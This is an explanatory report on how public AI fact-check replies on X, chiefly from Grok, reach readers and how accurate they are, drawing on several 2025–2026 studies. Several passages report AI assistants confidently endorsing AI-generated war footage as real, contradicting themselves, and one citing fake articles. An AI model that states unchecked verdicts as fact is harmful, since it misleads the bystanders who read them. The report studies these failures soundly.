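# How Public AI Replies on Social Media Affect Belief in Contested Claims

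## What public AI replies are and how they came to social media

A public AI reply is an answer that a social media platform's AI assistant posts publicly in a thread after a user tags it. The practice developed on X, formerly Twitter, around Grok, an assistant developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 41,735 interactions with Grok, mentions that people asked it about a rumour that Donald Trump had died in office. In such an exchange, someone might post that the president is dead, and a reader who is unsure might write "@grok is this true?" underneath. Seconds later, Grok's account answers below the question, perhaps saying that Trump is alive and that no reliable outlet has reported otherwise. The answer stays visible to anyone who opens the replies.

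The reader who tags the assistant is the requester, and the post about the president is the queried post. A bystander is anyone who reads the thread but didn't write the post or ask the question. Requesters were already paying attention to the claim, since they typed a question about it. Bystanders may not have doubted the claim, or even thought about it, before seeing the thread.

Anyone who opens a thread on X can read an AI reply posted there, whereas only the user sees a private chat with an AI assistant. A professional fact-check is an article that journalists research and publish on their own site about a claim they chose. A Community Note is a short comment written by X users, which X shows to everyone beneath the post once enough raters find it helpful.

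These forms overlap a little. Deepfake Watch's *Grok Your Facts?*, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, noted in spring 2025 that many replies cited BOOM and similar outlets as evidence. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, describes replies that cited professional fact-checkers during the 2026 war in Iran. So some of what bystanders read is human fact-checking relayed by an AI. But most replies give less evidence. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check? True!* (2026) studied 47,899 requests that users made to Grok in January and February 2026, using another AI model to sort the answers. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

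Grok also confirms claims more often than the older systems do. X lets contributors write a Community Note saying that a post is accurate, but never displays such a note on the post. Among professional fact-checkers, PolitiFact gives a rating of True or Mostly True in 11% of its articles and Snopes in 29%. Of the 24,439 queried posts for which Wack and Warren had an answer from Grok, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to give a verdict on the remaining 2.1%.

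### How the feature spread

xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, but the public replies came later. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, date Grok's integration into X to 7 March 2025. Other companies had put assistants into their social apps by then, though mostly for private conversation, as Meta did on Instagram. Grok had company on X almost from the start. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had an account called @AskPerplexity that answered tags in the same way, and The Quint, an Indian news site, described the two handles turning up under most posts that a heavy user would scroll past.

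xAI had not built Grok mainly to check facts. Users put it to that purpose, and wars and other fast-moving news seem to have pushed them towards it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an analysis of about 130,000 posts by a research group that studies disinformation, made this point about the fighting of June 2025. The same month saw protests in Los Angeles, and the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs connected with them. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* (2025) counted 434 replies that tagged Grok in response. Nearly 68% of them, or about 295, asked it to check the images. A bystander in a thread like that meets the same question again and again, and possibly a good many answers to it.

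In early August 2025, xAI opened the @grok feature to all X users, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. It did not publish the limits. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last seven days of that month. That week was unusual because requests jumped on 27 August, when Grok's account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views, and stayed high until about 1 September. Mei and colleagues suggest that the video may have caused the increase. Over the three months from mid-August, about 62% of posts that mentioned @grok received a reply. As of October 2026, according to Wack and Warren, X limits replies to Premium subscribers when demand is high. This restriction was not in force when they gathered their requests at the start of the year.

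Meta followed in May 2026 on Threads, its text-based rival to X. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* (2026) reported that an "early beta" had started in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore. Users there can tag @meta.ai in a post or a reply, and the assistant answers publicly. They can also mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts. The assistant runs on a Meta model, Muse Spark, so findings about Grok's accuracy may not apply to it.

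The public version of Meta AI on Threads is still a test. On 27 July 2026 Meta gave all Threads users worldwide a private chat with the assistant. Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* (2026) reported Meta's explanation that people wanted context without having to share their conversations publicly. Public replies remained limited to the original five countries, where people could mute the account but not block it, according to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026). Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026) reported that Meta was weighing feedback before any expansion. No wider release had been reported by early December 2026, and research on public AI replies has so far been limited to X.

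### How often people ask, and what they ask for

The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), for which Renault, Mosleh and Rand tried to collect every English-language fact-checking request that users made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of the paper gives a total of 1,671,841 requests. A later version, cited by Wack and Warren, gives 1,555,275, an average of around 6,400 a day. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported in *Grok is this true* that the question in its title was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on X, with 447,083 posts.

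Use in early 2026 looks heavier. Wack and Warren's 47,899 requests are a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok with one of a few stock phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The full number of such requests to Grok alone must have been close to 480,000 over those two months, or about 8,100 a day. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because they searched for their own set of phrases, which could explain part of the difference.

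How large a part of the assistants' work this is depends on who does the sorting.

| Study | What it covered | How it sorted requests | Share asking for a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | English fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, February to September 2025 | Fact-checking requests as a share of all interactions | 7.6% |
| Bobek and colleagues | 169,137 requests to Grok in many languages, March to May 2025 | One label for each request | 17.8% |
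| Mei and colleagues | 41,735 interactions with Grok in many languages, August to November 2025 | Several labels allowed | 21.7% |

The two higher figures come from AI models that read each request along with some of the surrounding thread, which probably catches requests that do not use a stock phrase. The models also make mistakes. Mei and colleagues found that theirs sometimes mistook an argument with Grok for a fact-check, and in both studies, agreement between the model and human readers was good but not close to perfect. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of about a fifth of requests to Grok.

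Most of the other requests were for information, such as who is in a picture or where a surname comes from. Bobek and colleagues put these at 36.6% of all requests, debate at 12.5% and humour at 9.9%. About four in five requests were replies to something already in a thread. Politics was the most common topic, at 38.0%, with entertainment close behind. Of the people who called on Grok in the sample, 76.8% did so only once. The 1.56 million requests leave out many others, because only about half of the posts tagging Grok are in English, by Mei and colleagues' count.

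Some users ask Grok for a fact-check to support their side of an argument or to mock someone, not because they doubt a claim. Mei and colleagues sorted interactions by the role Grok played. The second most common role, at 19.4%, was the Advocate, in which a user in a dispute asks Grok to back up a point. The Truth Arbiter, in which users want a contested matter settled, made up 11.2%. Other people tag Grok to mock the author of a post. In Wack and Warren's data, an AI model classed 24.4% of requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question, while Renault and colleagues set aside roughly 5% as humorous. The two teams measured different things, so the true share of insincere requests is unclear. Insincere requesters may want the answer to use against someone else, in which case any change of mind would have to happen among bystanders.

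Of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample, 89.8% concerned whether a stated claim was factually correct. Only 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic, so Newsom's photographs were an unusual case. Another 4.6% concerned whether someone had really said a quotation.

### Measuring what a reader believes

Suppose a survey asks a reader how true two claims seem, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One is the false rumour that Trump has died, and the other is a true report that a bridge in the reader's town has closed. One step on the scale is a belief point. The reader rates the rumour 30 and the bridge report 60.

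Belief accuracy is how closely ratings like these match the facts. One simple way to score it is to average the rating for each true claim and 100 minus the rating for each false one. The reader scores 70 on the rumour and 60 on the bridge, for a belief accuracy of 65. Renault and colleagues used belief accuracy as the outcome in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans.

Discernment is the gap between a person's belief in true claims and their belief in false ones, here 60 minus 30, or 30 points. Researchers who study news headlines use the term often; it appears, for instance, in the title of *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023). With equal numbers of true and false claims, and the scoring above, the two measures carry the same information:

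belief accuracy = 50 + discernment / 2

When a study uses unequal numbers of true and false claims, discernment and belief accuracy can change by different amounts, which affects how much the study can show. If the same reader sees a long run of corrections and starts to trust everything a little less, belief in the false rumour might fall from 30 to 20 and belief in the true claim about the bridge from 60 to 50. Discernment would still be 30 and belief accuracy still 65, because the reader has become more suspicious without getting any better at telling true from false. A study that asked only about the rumour would have found a 10-point improvement.

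The reader could wrongly believe the rumour, which would be an incorrect acceptance, or wrongly doubt the bridge report, which would be an incorrect rejection. Wack and Warren use these terms and borrow the idea from signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell true from false and a general tendency to believe or disbelieve as separate. Incorrect rejection matters more for public AI replies than for most corrections. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the queried posts on which it gives a clear answer are true, and the people who asked about those posts were doubting something accurate. Americans seem to expect this. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 adults how often Grok's verdict would be "true", the median answer was in the 45% to 54% range.

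Not every study measures belief on a scale of 0 to 100. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is the standardised effect, or d. If people who saw a reply rate the rumour at 30 on average, people who did not see it rate it at 40, and the standard deviation is 25, the size of d is 10 / 25 = 0.4. A shift of 0.6 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 also gives 0.4. Because d depends on the spread as well as the shift, the same 10-point difference would give 0.5 if the standard deviation were 20.

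### From a reply to public belief

The effect of a public AI reply on public belief depends, in order, on who sees it, what verdict it gives, how readers respond, and how long any change lasts. Weakness at an early step limits the effect of the later ones. Suppose 1,000 people read a queried post and 10 of them also see the reply, which is plausible given that half of Grok's replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. If the reply moves each of those 10 people 10 belief points towards the truth, the average change across all 1,000 readers is 0.1 points, and if half of that shift fades within a month, 0.05 points remain. If the verdict was wrong, the same calculation gives the average shift away from the truth.

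## Who sees the replies, and when

A typical public reply from Grok gets a few dozen views, based on two large collections of exchanges on X. A third collection can be used to compare the timing of the replies with that of Community Notes.

Bobek and colleagues searched X for Grok's replies minute by minute from 7 March to 28 May 2025. They traced each reply to the request that prompted it and the post the request was about, which left them with 169,137 exchanges about 69,157 posts. Mei and colleagues collected 500 English-language replies a day from 15 August to 17 November 2025, taking more at hours when Grok was usually busier. They checked each reply's view count 48 hours later. Wack and Warren had no view counts, but they matched the posts in their sample of requests from early 2026 against every Community Note that X had released by 1 October. For this comparison they kept only posts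 that were still online and opened a thread, because Community Notes rarely address replies. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts.

| | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Wack and Warren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March to May 2025 | August to November 2025 | January and February 2026 |
| Size | 169,137 exchanges | 41,735 exchanges | 47,899 requests |
| Kind of request | Any, in many languages | Any, in English | Stock fact-checking phrases |
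| Median views of a reply | 44 | 20 after 48 hours | – |
| Median time from opening post to request | 5.18 hours | 7.8 hours | – |
| Median time from request to reply | 2.68 minutes | – | 59 seconds |

The two view counts differ by a factor of about two, which is not surprising. Bobek and colleagues do not say how old the replies were when they counted views, and their sample includes many languages. xAI also opened the feature to all users in August 2025, which may have brought in requesters with smaller audiences. Both teams found that the median reply got no likes. By contrast, the median opening post in Mei and colleagues' sample already had 39,304 views when they first collected the thread, often only hours after the post went up.

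### Why a typical reply gets so few views

X puts opening posts into people's feeds, but replies mostly reach people who open the thread and scroll. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 6.4% of the requests to Grok were opening posts, 36.7% were direct replies to the opening post, and the other 57% were further down the thread, with Grok's answers below them.

Plain fact-checking requests may appear higher in a thread than that. In Wack and Warren's sample, 87% of the requests about posts still online were direct replies to an opening post, but Mei and colleagues found that fact-checking was more common deep in a thread than near the top. The difference probably comes from what each team counted. Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true", which people tend to type under a post they have just read. Mei and colleagues sorted exchanges with an AI model, which also included people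 disputing facts with each other or with Grok in the middle of an argument. If this explains the difference, Grok's answer to a simple "is this true?" is more visible than its average reply.

Requests to verify a post also come late. Bobek and colleagues found that they arrived a median of 6.03 hours after the post, later than any other kind of request, while requests for jokes took about 16 minutes. Most of the delay comes from waiting for somebody to doubt the post and ask. Grok took only two or three minutes to reply, less than 1% of the six hours, so its improvement to 59 seconds by early 2026 cannot have made much difference to who sees an answer. Mei and colleagues think that most of the attention on a thread has probably passed by the time somebody asks, although they did not track when people viewed the opening posts.

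The requesters have small audiences. Half of those in Mei and colleagues' sample had 184 followers or fewer, and on average they had far fewer followers than the people whose threads they replied in. They also posted slightly more often at quiet times of day in the United States. Mei and colleagues say position and timing partly explain the low reach. Nobody has moved the same reply to different places in a thread to see how much each factor matters.

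Grok left about 38% of tags unanswered in that period. When Mei and colleagues went back after 48 hours, about 15% of the replies they had collected were gone, and in most of the cases they checked by hand, the requester's post was gone too. Requesters who dislike Grok's answer may therefore be able to remove it by deleting their question, though it is unclear how many delete requests for that reason.

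There is also some evidence that people respond less warmly to Grok than to each other. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, gathered 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025 and compared its replies with human replies in the same threads. They estimated that Grok's got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies, and suggest that its neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off. But they did not compare views, so fewer people may have seen Grok's replies. Grok was ahead only on quotes, with 0.68 per reply against 0.55, though the margins of error overlap. A quote shows the reply to the quoting user's followers, so some replies probably reach more people than their place in the thread would suggest.

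Migliarini and colleagues also report an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply, about 50 times the 0.78 that Mei and colleagues found. Mei and colleagues sampled individual replies, taking more from the hours when Grok was usually busier. Migliarini and colleagues collected whole threads through a third-party service and do not say they chose them at random, so their collection probably leans towards busy threads. A few very popular threads can also raise an average substantially, and the same problem affects the view counts.

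### Why the median is not enough

Half of the replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 views or fewer, but the mean was 147. For example, if nine replies got 20 views each and the tenth got 1,290, the median would be 20 and the mean 147, as in the real data, and the tenth reply would account for 88% of the views.

Grok's replies averaged 147 views. If the less-viewed half had at most 20 views each, that half adds at most 10 views to the mean, or about 7%. The other half therefore got at least 93% of the views, so a bystander who sees a Grok reply is usually seeing one of the more widely viewed ones.

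The median view count describes a typical request, whose audience may be little more than the requester and the people already arguing in the thread. Bobek and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion from their median of 44. But the total effect on belief depends on the mean, because a reply with 100,000 views has as many chances to change someone's mind as 5,000 replies with 20 views each. Likewise, an accuracy rate that counts every reply equally gives half its weight to replies with 20 views or fewer, even though an error in one popular reply could have more effect than many correct answers that hardly anybody read.

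Popular replies are probably those under viral posts, where people ask for fact-checks most often. Indicator runs a public dashboard of the posts that draw the most English-language fact-checking requests to Grok, because it considers a cluster of requests a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. In Wack and Warren's data, the middle fifth of queried posts by popularity had a median of 4,394 likes, and the top fifth had a median of 36,039.

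### How many views a day

Mei and colleagues' figures are enough for a rough estimate of the total. Grok posted an average of 13,088 replies an hour in all languages, so:

13,088 replies × 24 hours × 147 views ≈ 46 million views a day

The number of those views that went to fact-checks depends on which published share of fact-checking requests is most accurate. Mei and colleagues' own 21.7% gives about 10 million a day, while Renault and colleagues' 7.6% gives about 3.5 million. A stricter estimate starts from the stock-phrase requests in Wack and Warren's sample, which work out to roughly 8,100 a day, and assumes that each got an answer with the average number of views.

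| What counts as a fact-check | Replies a day | Views a day |
|---|---|---|
| 21.7% of all replies (Mei and colleagues) | 68,000 | 10 million |
| 17.8% of all replies (Bobek and colleagues) | 56,000 | 8.2 million |
| 7.6% of all replies (Renault and colleagues) | 24,000 | 3.5 million |
| Stock-phrase requests in early 2026 (Wack and Warren) | 8,100 | 1.2 million |

All four rows are based on the assumption that people see fact-checks as often as Grok's other replies. People may see fact-checks more often if plain fact-checking requests do sit nearer the top of the thread, but Bobek and colleagues found that verification requests come latest, which suggests the opposite. The estimates are also based on the assumption that replies in other languages get as many views as replies in English, because Mei and colleagues counted views only for English replies. Counting only the English replies,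 about 8,500 an hour, lowers the total from 46 million to 30 million.

The mean of 147 views is uncertain. It comes from the 35,375 replies that were still online after 48 hours, and a single reply with a million views would have raised it by 28. Sampling chance could therefore have moved the estimate of daily views by several million in either direction. The mean also excludes views gained after 48 hours.

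A view means that a reply appeared on a screen, whether or not anybody read it, and one person can account for many views. If 500 people scroll through a thread with 20 answers from Grok, that makes 10,000 views. People who return to check the answers to their own questions add more. None of the datasets identifies the viewers, so the number of different people who see a fact-check from Grok on a given day is unknown. It must be smaller than the number of views, and it could be much smaller in threads where dozens of users ask the same question.

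The latest published view counts appear to be those from Mei and colleagues, which end in November 2025. Usage may have grown since then, but X now restricts replies at busy times, so the current total could be higher or lower. Wack and Warren had to use likes as a stand-in for reach in 2026.

### Verdicts and Community Notes on the same posts

People who see a verdict are about as likely to see Grok confirm a post as reject it. In Wack and Warren's final sample, Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Weighting posts by likes gives 50.7%. The share falls from 54.9% among the least-liked fifth of posts to 49.1% among the most-liked fifth. Counting every answer separately gives 46.9%, because the posts that Grok judged false drew more requests. By topic, the share ranges from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science, climate and the environment.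 All of these figures are based on Grok's own verdicts, so they depend on how often Grok is right.

Community Notes can reach many more people per post than Grok replies, because X attaches a displayed note to the post itself and readers do not have to open the thread to see it. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the 635 queried posts with a displayed note averaged 4.2 million views each. The distribution of views also has a long tail, so this average is only a rough guide to scale. If only 1% of a post's 4.2 million views came after the note went up, that would be about 42,000 views, as many as 290 average Grok replies would get.

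Few posts ever get a displayed note, though. Those 635 were 0.9% of the posts that Bobek and colleagues linked to Grok requests, and the share was 2.2% among posts where the request was for verification. In Wack and Warren's later sample, 3.3% of posts (968) had a displayed note. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the posts in that sample, so most posts with notes never showed one. Weighting by likes raises the displayed share to 5.3%, which may be a little low because displayed notes tend to reduce the likes a post later gets.

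Notes also arrive later. Among Wack and Warren's 968 posts, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, and only 5.7% of the posts had one before that request. Because they sampled one request in ten, the true first request must often have come earlier, so the real gap is probably longer. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok replied before the note appeared on 85.7% of the posts that eventually displayed one. They estimated a typical gap of about 15 hours for verification requests by subtracting the median request time from the median note time, but those medians come from different sets of posts. Wack and Warren's method is better because they measured the gap on each post.

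The difference is even greater for true posts, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on 1,557 of the queried posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them. X did display notes flagging posts as misleading on 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true and 7.0% of those it judged false. Someone who wrongly doubts an accurate post can see it confirmed in a public reply from Grok, if they find the reply, but not in a displayed note.

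The two systems seem to operate mostly independently. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a displayed note, after accounting for popularity and other features of the posts. But there is some evidence that Grok has drawn effort away from notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected note-writing activity forward from the three months before Grok arrived on X. Note requests, notes, ratings and numbers of contributors all fell below the projection in the three months afterwards. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. If Grok is replacing some notes, some readers who would have seen a correction on the post itself will now see one only if they scroll through the replies.

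### What higher ranking would change

The low reach of a typical reply is partly X's choice, since X decides the order in which people see replies. In the earlier example, 10 of a post's 1,000 readers saw a reply that moved each of them 10 belief points, for an average shift of 0.1 points. If X put the answer directly under the post, and 600 readers had left before somebody asked but half of the remaining 400 saw the answer, the average shift would be 2 points, or 20 times as large. A wrong verdict would also do 20 times as much damage. Prompting people to ask sooner would increase the effect further, while making Grok answer faster would add almost nothing.

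Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* describes a 2026 ranking change that makes a user's posts and replies more visible to mutuals, people who follow the user and whom the user follows back. That could help friends of the person who asked Grok find the question, and perhaps Grok's answer below it, but it would do little for strangers reading the thread. Social Media Today reported that X was also testing a thumbs-down button on replies, with "AI generated" and "Incorrect or misleading" among the reasons users could pick. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the button was not meant to influence what gets traction across the app.

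A platform that wanted to rank AI replies higher would also have to decide which one to promote, because popular posts collect many replies that do not always agree. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok judged 233 posts true in one reply and false in another. At most 4,530 posts had more than one clear verdict, so the verdicts conflicted on at least 5% of the posts where a conflict was possible. In those threads, the platform's choice would determine whether most readers saw Grok confirm or reject the claim.

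## How often the replies are right

The newest estimate from Renault and colleagues is that Grok's verdicts match a professional fact-checker's a little under 60% of the time, about as often as two professional fact-checkers match each other. The figure measures agreement, not accuracy, and it averages over very different kinds of posts. AI assistants do much better on claims that somebody has already investigated than on fresh footage from a war.

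### How an assistant reaches a verdict

When a user tags Grok, it can draw on the request, the post in question, the rest of the thread, searches of the web and X, and what its language model learned in training. It has to work out which claim the user means, find evidence, decide whether the evidence settles the matter, and reply in a few sentences.

Replies can go wrong when a user asks only "Is this true?", because the question doesn't specify which part of a post is in doubt, and a post may use correct numbers to make a misleading point. The Quint followed a thread that used an education survey to compared two Indian states, Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Grok and Perplexity both endorsed the post. Perplexity's answer changed when another user reworded the question, and a more detailed prompt produced an explanation of why the comparison might mislead.

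The replies can also be ambiguous. In Wack and Warren's study, two people sorted the verdicts in the same 100 Grok replies as true, false, mixed or declined, and chose the same category for 84. When both saw a clear true or false verdict, they agreed on which it was 99% of the time, so the difficulty was in telling a hedged verdict from a clear one.

AI systems may also be unable to reach the evidence they need. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, built an AI system that drafts Community Notes about US elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) explains that state and local government sites frequently block automated visitors. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook, where a person can read the explanation but her bot may not be able to retrieve it. The bot then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information.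 Some fact-checking organisations also block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. In a global survey cited by ASL19, 14.6% did so, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren coded named a source or gave a link, so bystanders usually can't tell what Grok found. Grok may have searched for the other answers without mentioning it, so they are not necessarily guesses.

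Some of the sources that AI models cite are unreliable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked one of Google's Gemini models whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. The model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles III had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

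Grok's sources can also be circular, because it cites Community Notes and AI systems write a growing share of them. Indicator found that AI-written notes averaged 11% of displayed notes in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. According to DiResta, X runs the six AI note writers that dominate the programme. The Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated a new video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never displayed the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. If Grok cited a mistaken AI-written note, bystanders would see what looked like two independent sources. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

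AI replies are harder to get right during breaking news. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor who studies misinformation, says in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) that language models have no existing body of information about current events. Searching helps only if somebody has already established the facts. DiResta points out that on election day, the officials who could explain a suspicious video are busy running the election. According to Indicator, Grok has confidently spread false information about events including the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran.

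### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of posts that users had asked the bots about. They then compared the bots' ratings with the fact-checkers', and the fact-checkers' ratings with one another. The figures changed between versions of the paper. The September 2026 version has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and its figures below come from Wack and Warren.

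| Version | Posts | Grok and a fact-checker | Perplexity and a fact-checker | Two fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 57.7% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | – | 59.3% |

In February, both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. By September, the gap for Grok was 1.4 points, too small to mean much in a sample of 188 posts.

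Most of the change is probably due to chance. A percentage near 60 has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 posts and about 3.6 points with 188. Grok's figure rose by 3.4 points and the fact-checkers' own figure fell by 4.7, and neither change is surprising when the sample nearly doubles.

The comparison may also have changed. The later version excludes joke answers. Any in the February sample would have counted as disagreements and lowered the bots' scores. Wack and Warren also attribute the 57.9% to the Grok-3 model, while the February figure was for the bot that replies on X. In February, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok reached through its API, the interface that software developers use, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot did. If the September figure was measured through the API, some of the improvement comes from testing a different system.

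The September sample is larger, so it deserves more weight. But the claim that the replies are "level with professional fact-checkers" is safe only if it allows for a difference of several points in either direction.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two fact-checkers, Ana and Ben, each rate the same 100 claims as true or false. Each gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on about 64 claims (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on about 68. Treating that 68% agreement rate as a measure of accuracy would understate how often each fact-checker is right.

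Now add three different bots.

| Bot | Claims it gets right | Agreement with Ana | Agreement with Ben | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own unrelated mistakes | 80 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Copies Ana's verdicts | 80 | 100% | 68% | 84% |
| Is always right | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The bot that is never wrong gets an agreement score of only 80%, because Ana and Ben are each wrong a fifth of the time. The bot that copies Ana scores higher. Grok sometimes relies on published fact-checks, and a hired fact-checker rating the same post may well read the same articles, so some of the agreement between them could come from copying the same sources.

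The real ratings were also harder than a choice between true and false. Fact-checkers who agree on the facts can still differ over whether a misleading post that contains a correct number is mixed or false, and this lowers the agreement score.

Disagreement between the bots gives some idea of how often they are wrong without relying on human ratings. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. If each of those claims was either true or false, one bot was wrong each time, so their error rates on these posts must add up to at least 13.6%.

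Wack and Warren ran a similar check on requests from early 2026. They gave 600 of them to a Perplexity model that searches the web. Where it could reach a judgement, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. Taken together, the two systems contradicted each other on about 18% of the posts that Grok had clearly called true or false. If they were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, each would be right about 90% of the time on such posts:

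(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

The true error rate is probably above 10%, because the comparison can't detect mistakes that both systems make, for instance when both find the same false report. The estimate also covers only clear verdicts. Of the 167 posts that Grok rated mixed and Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity judged 100 accurate, so Grok may often hedge on posts that are true. Hedged answers count as disagreements when a fact-checker gives a clear rating, which helps explain how a bot could be right on roughly nine clear verdicts in ten and still match a fact-checker less than 60% of the time.

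The bots' replies can also be compared with displayed Community Notes, though contributors and raters choose which posts get one. The first version of Renault and colleagues' study, as Glauser reports it, found that the bots rated true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had deemed misleading. Wack and Warren's counts imply that Grok did the same in early 2026 for about a fifth of the noted posts on which it gave a clear verdict. But 37.4% of the notes in those cases dealt with framing, context or minor details and did not dispute the central claim. On roughly 12% of the noted posts, Grok confirmed a claim that the note disputed.

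### Claims that fact-checkers have already covered

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of language models on political claims. It tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could predict the ratings PolitiFact gave to claims between 2007 and October 2024. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, but not Grok, and all dated from early 2025 or earlier.

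PolitiFact's scale has six steps, from True to Pants on Fire, so the task is much harder than sorting claims into true and false. DeVerna and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3, a far weaker model, got nearly 70% right when it had only two choices. They scored the models they tested with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it used a label with the share it found of the claims that deserved that label. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 at most.

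Without outside information, the standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3, so the weakest were no better than guessing. Versions that reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search helped some models more. GPT-4o rose from 0.27 to about 0.77, while Google's models got worse and rarely cited a page.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, picked by a search tool that put the right one among the top six results 98% of the time. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90, and scores across all the models rose by an average of 233%. The researchers conclude that lack of access to the right information limits the models more than their reasoning does.

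That conclusion is plausible, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy the label, like the bot that copied Ana. Even the ordinary web-search versions of GPT-4o and its smaller sibling linked to the original PolitiFact article in about 45% of their answers. The 0.90 therefore shows how well an assistant can do once a professional has checked the claim and the assistant has found the article. Many of the posts that people ask Grok about are too new or too obscure to have a fact-check the assistant could find, and the study did not cover breaking news.

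### Images, video and war

In June 2025, after Iran's retaliatory strikes on Israel, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and tagged Grok, which called it "likely fabricated". Users kept tagging Grok, 353 times in all, and it answered 312 times. DFRLab found that 31% of the answers posted before a Community Note appeared said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share was 34% when it included answers that named a different airport.

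Grok's answers sometimes changed within the same minute. Some described text in the video reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but a few replies still treated the footage as real. Bystanders therefore got different information depending on which reply they read. If a platform had displayed Grok's most common answer instead of the highest-ranked one, it would at least not have endorsed the fake video as real.

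Grok repeatedly said that another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real. It cited coverage by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, but accurate reports that missiles had hit the city could not show that the clip was genuine.

Grok was more consistent about a post, seen over four million times, claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it said that it could not verify the claim. That was cautious but not very useful, since the post's author had published the same story as an April Fool's joke.

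Evidence from the 2026 war in Iran is more favourable but narrower. ASL19 counted the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's own fact-checking service. Mentions rose from three on 27 February to 147 on 28 February, when the war began, and 214 the next day. By 8 April there had been 560, in 17 languages. Many concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Factnameh traced key footage to the school while other users were claiming that it came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok repeated the finding to people who asked. An assistant can therefore pass on a local fact-checker's work within hours, including evidence that doubted footage is authentic. But ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, not Grok's mistakes elsewhere, though it acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material.

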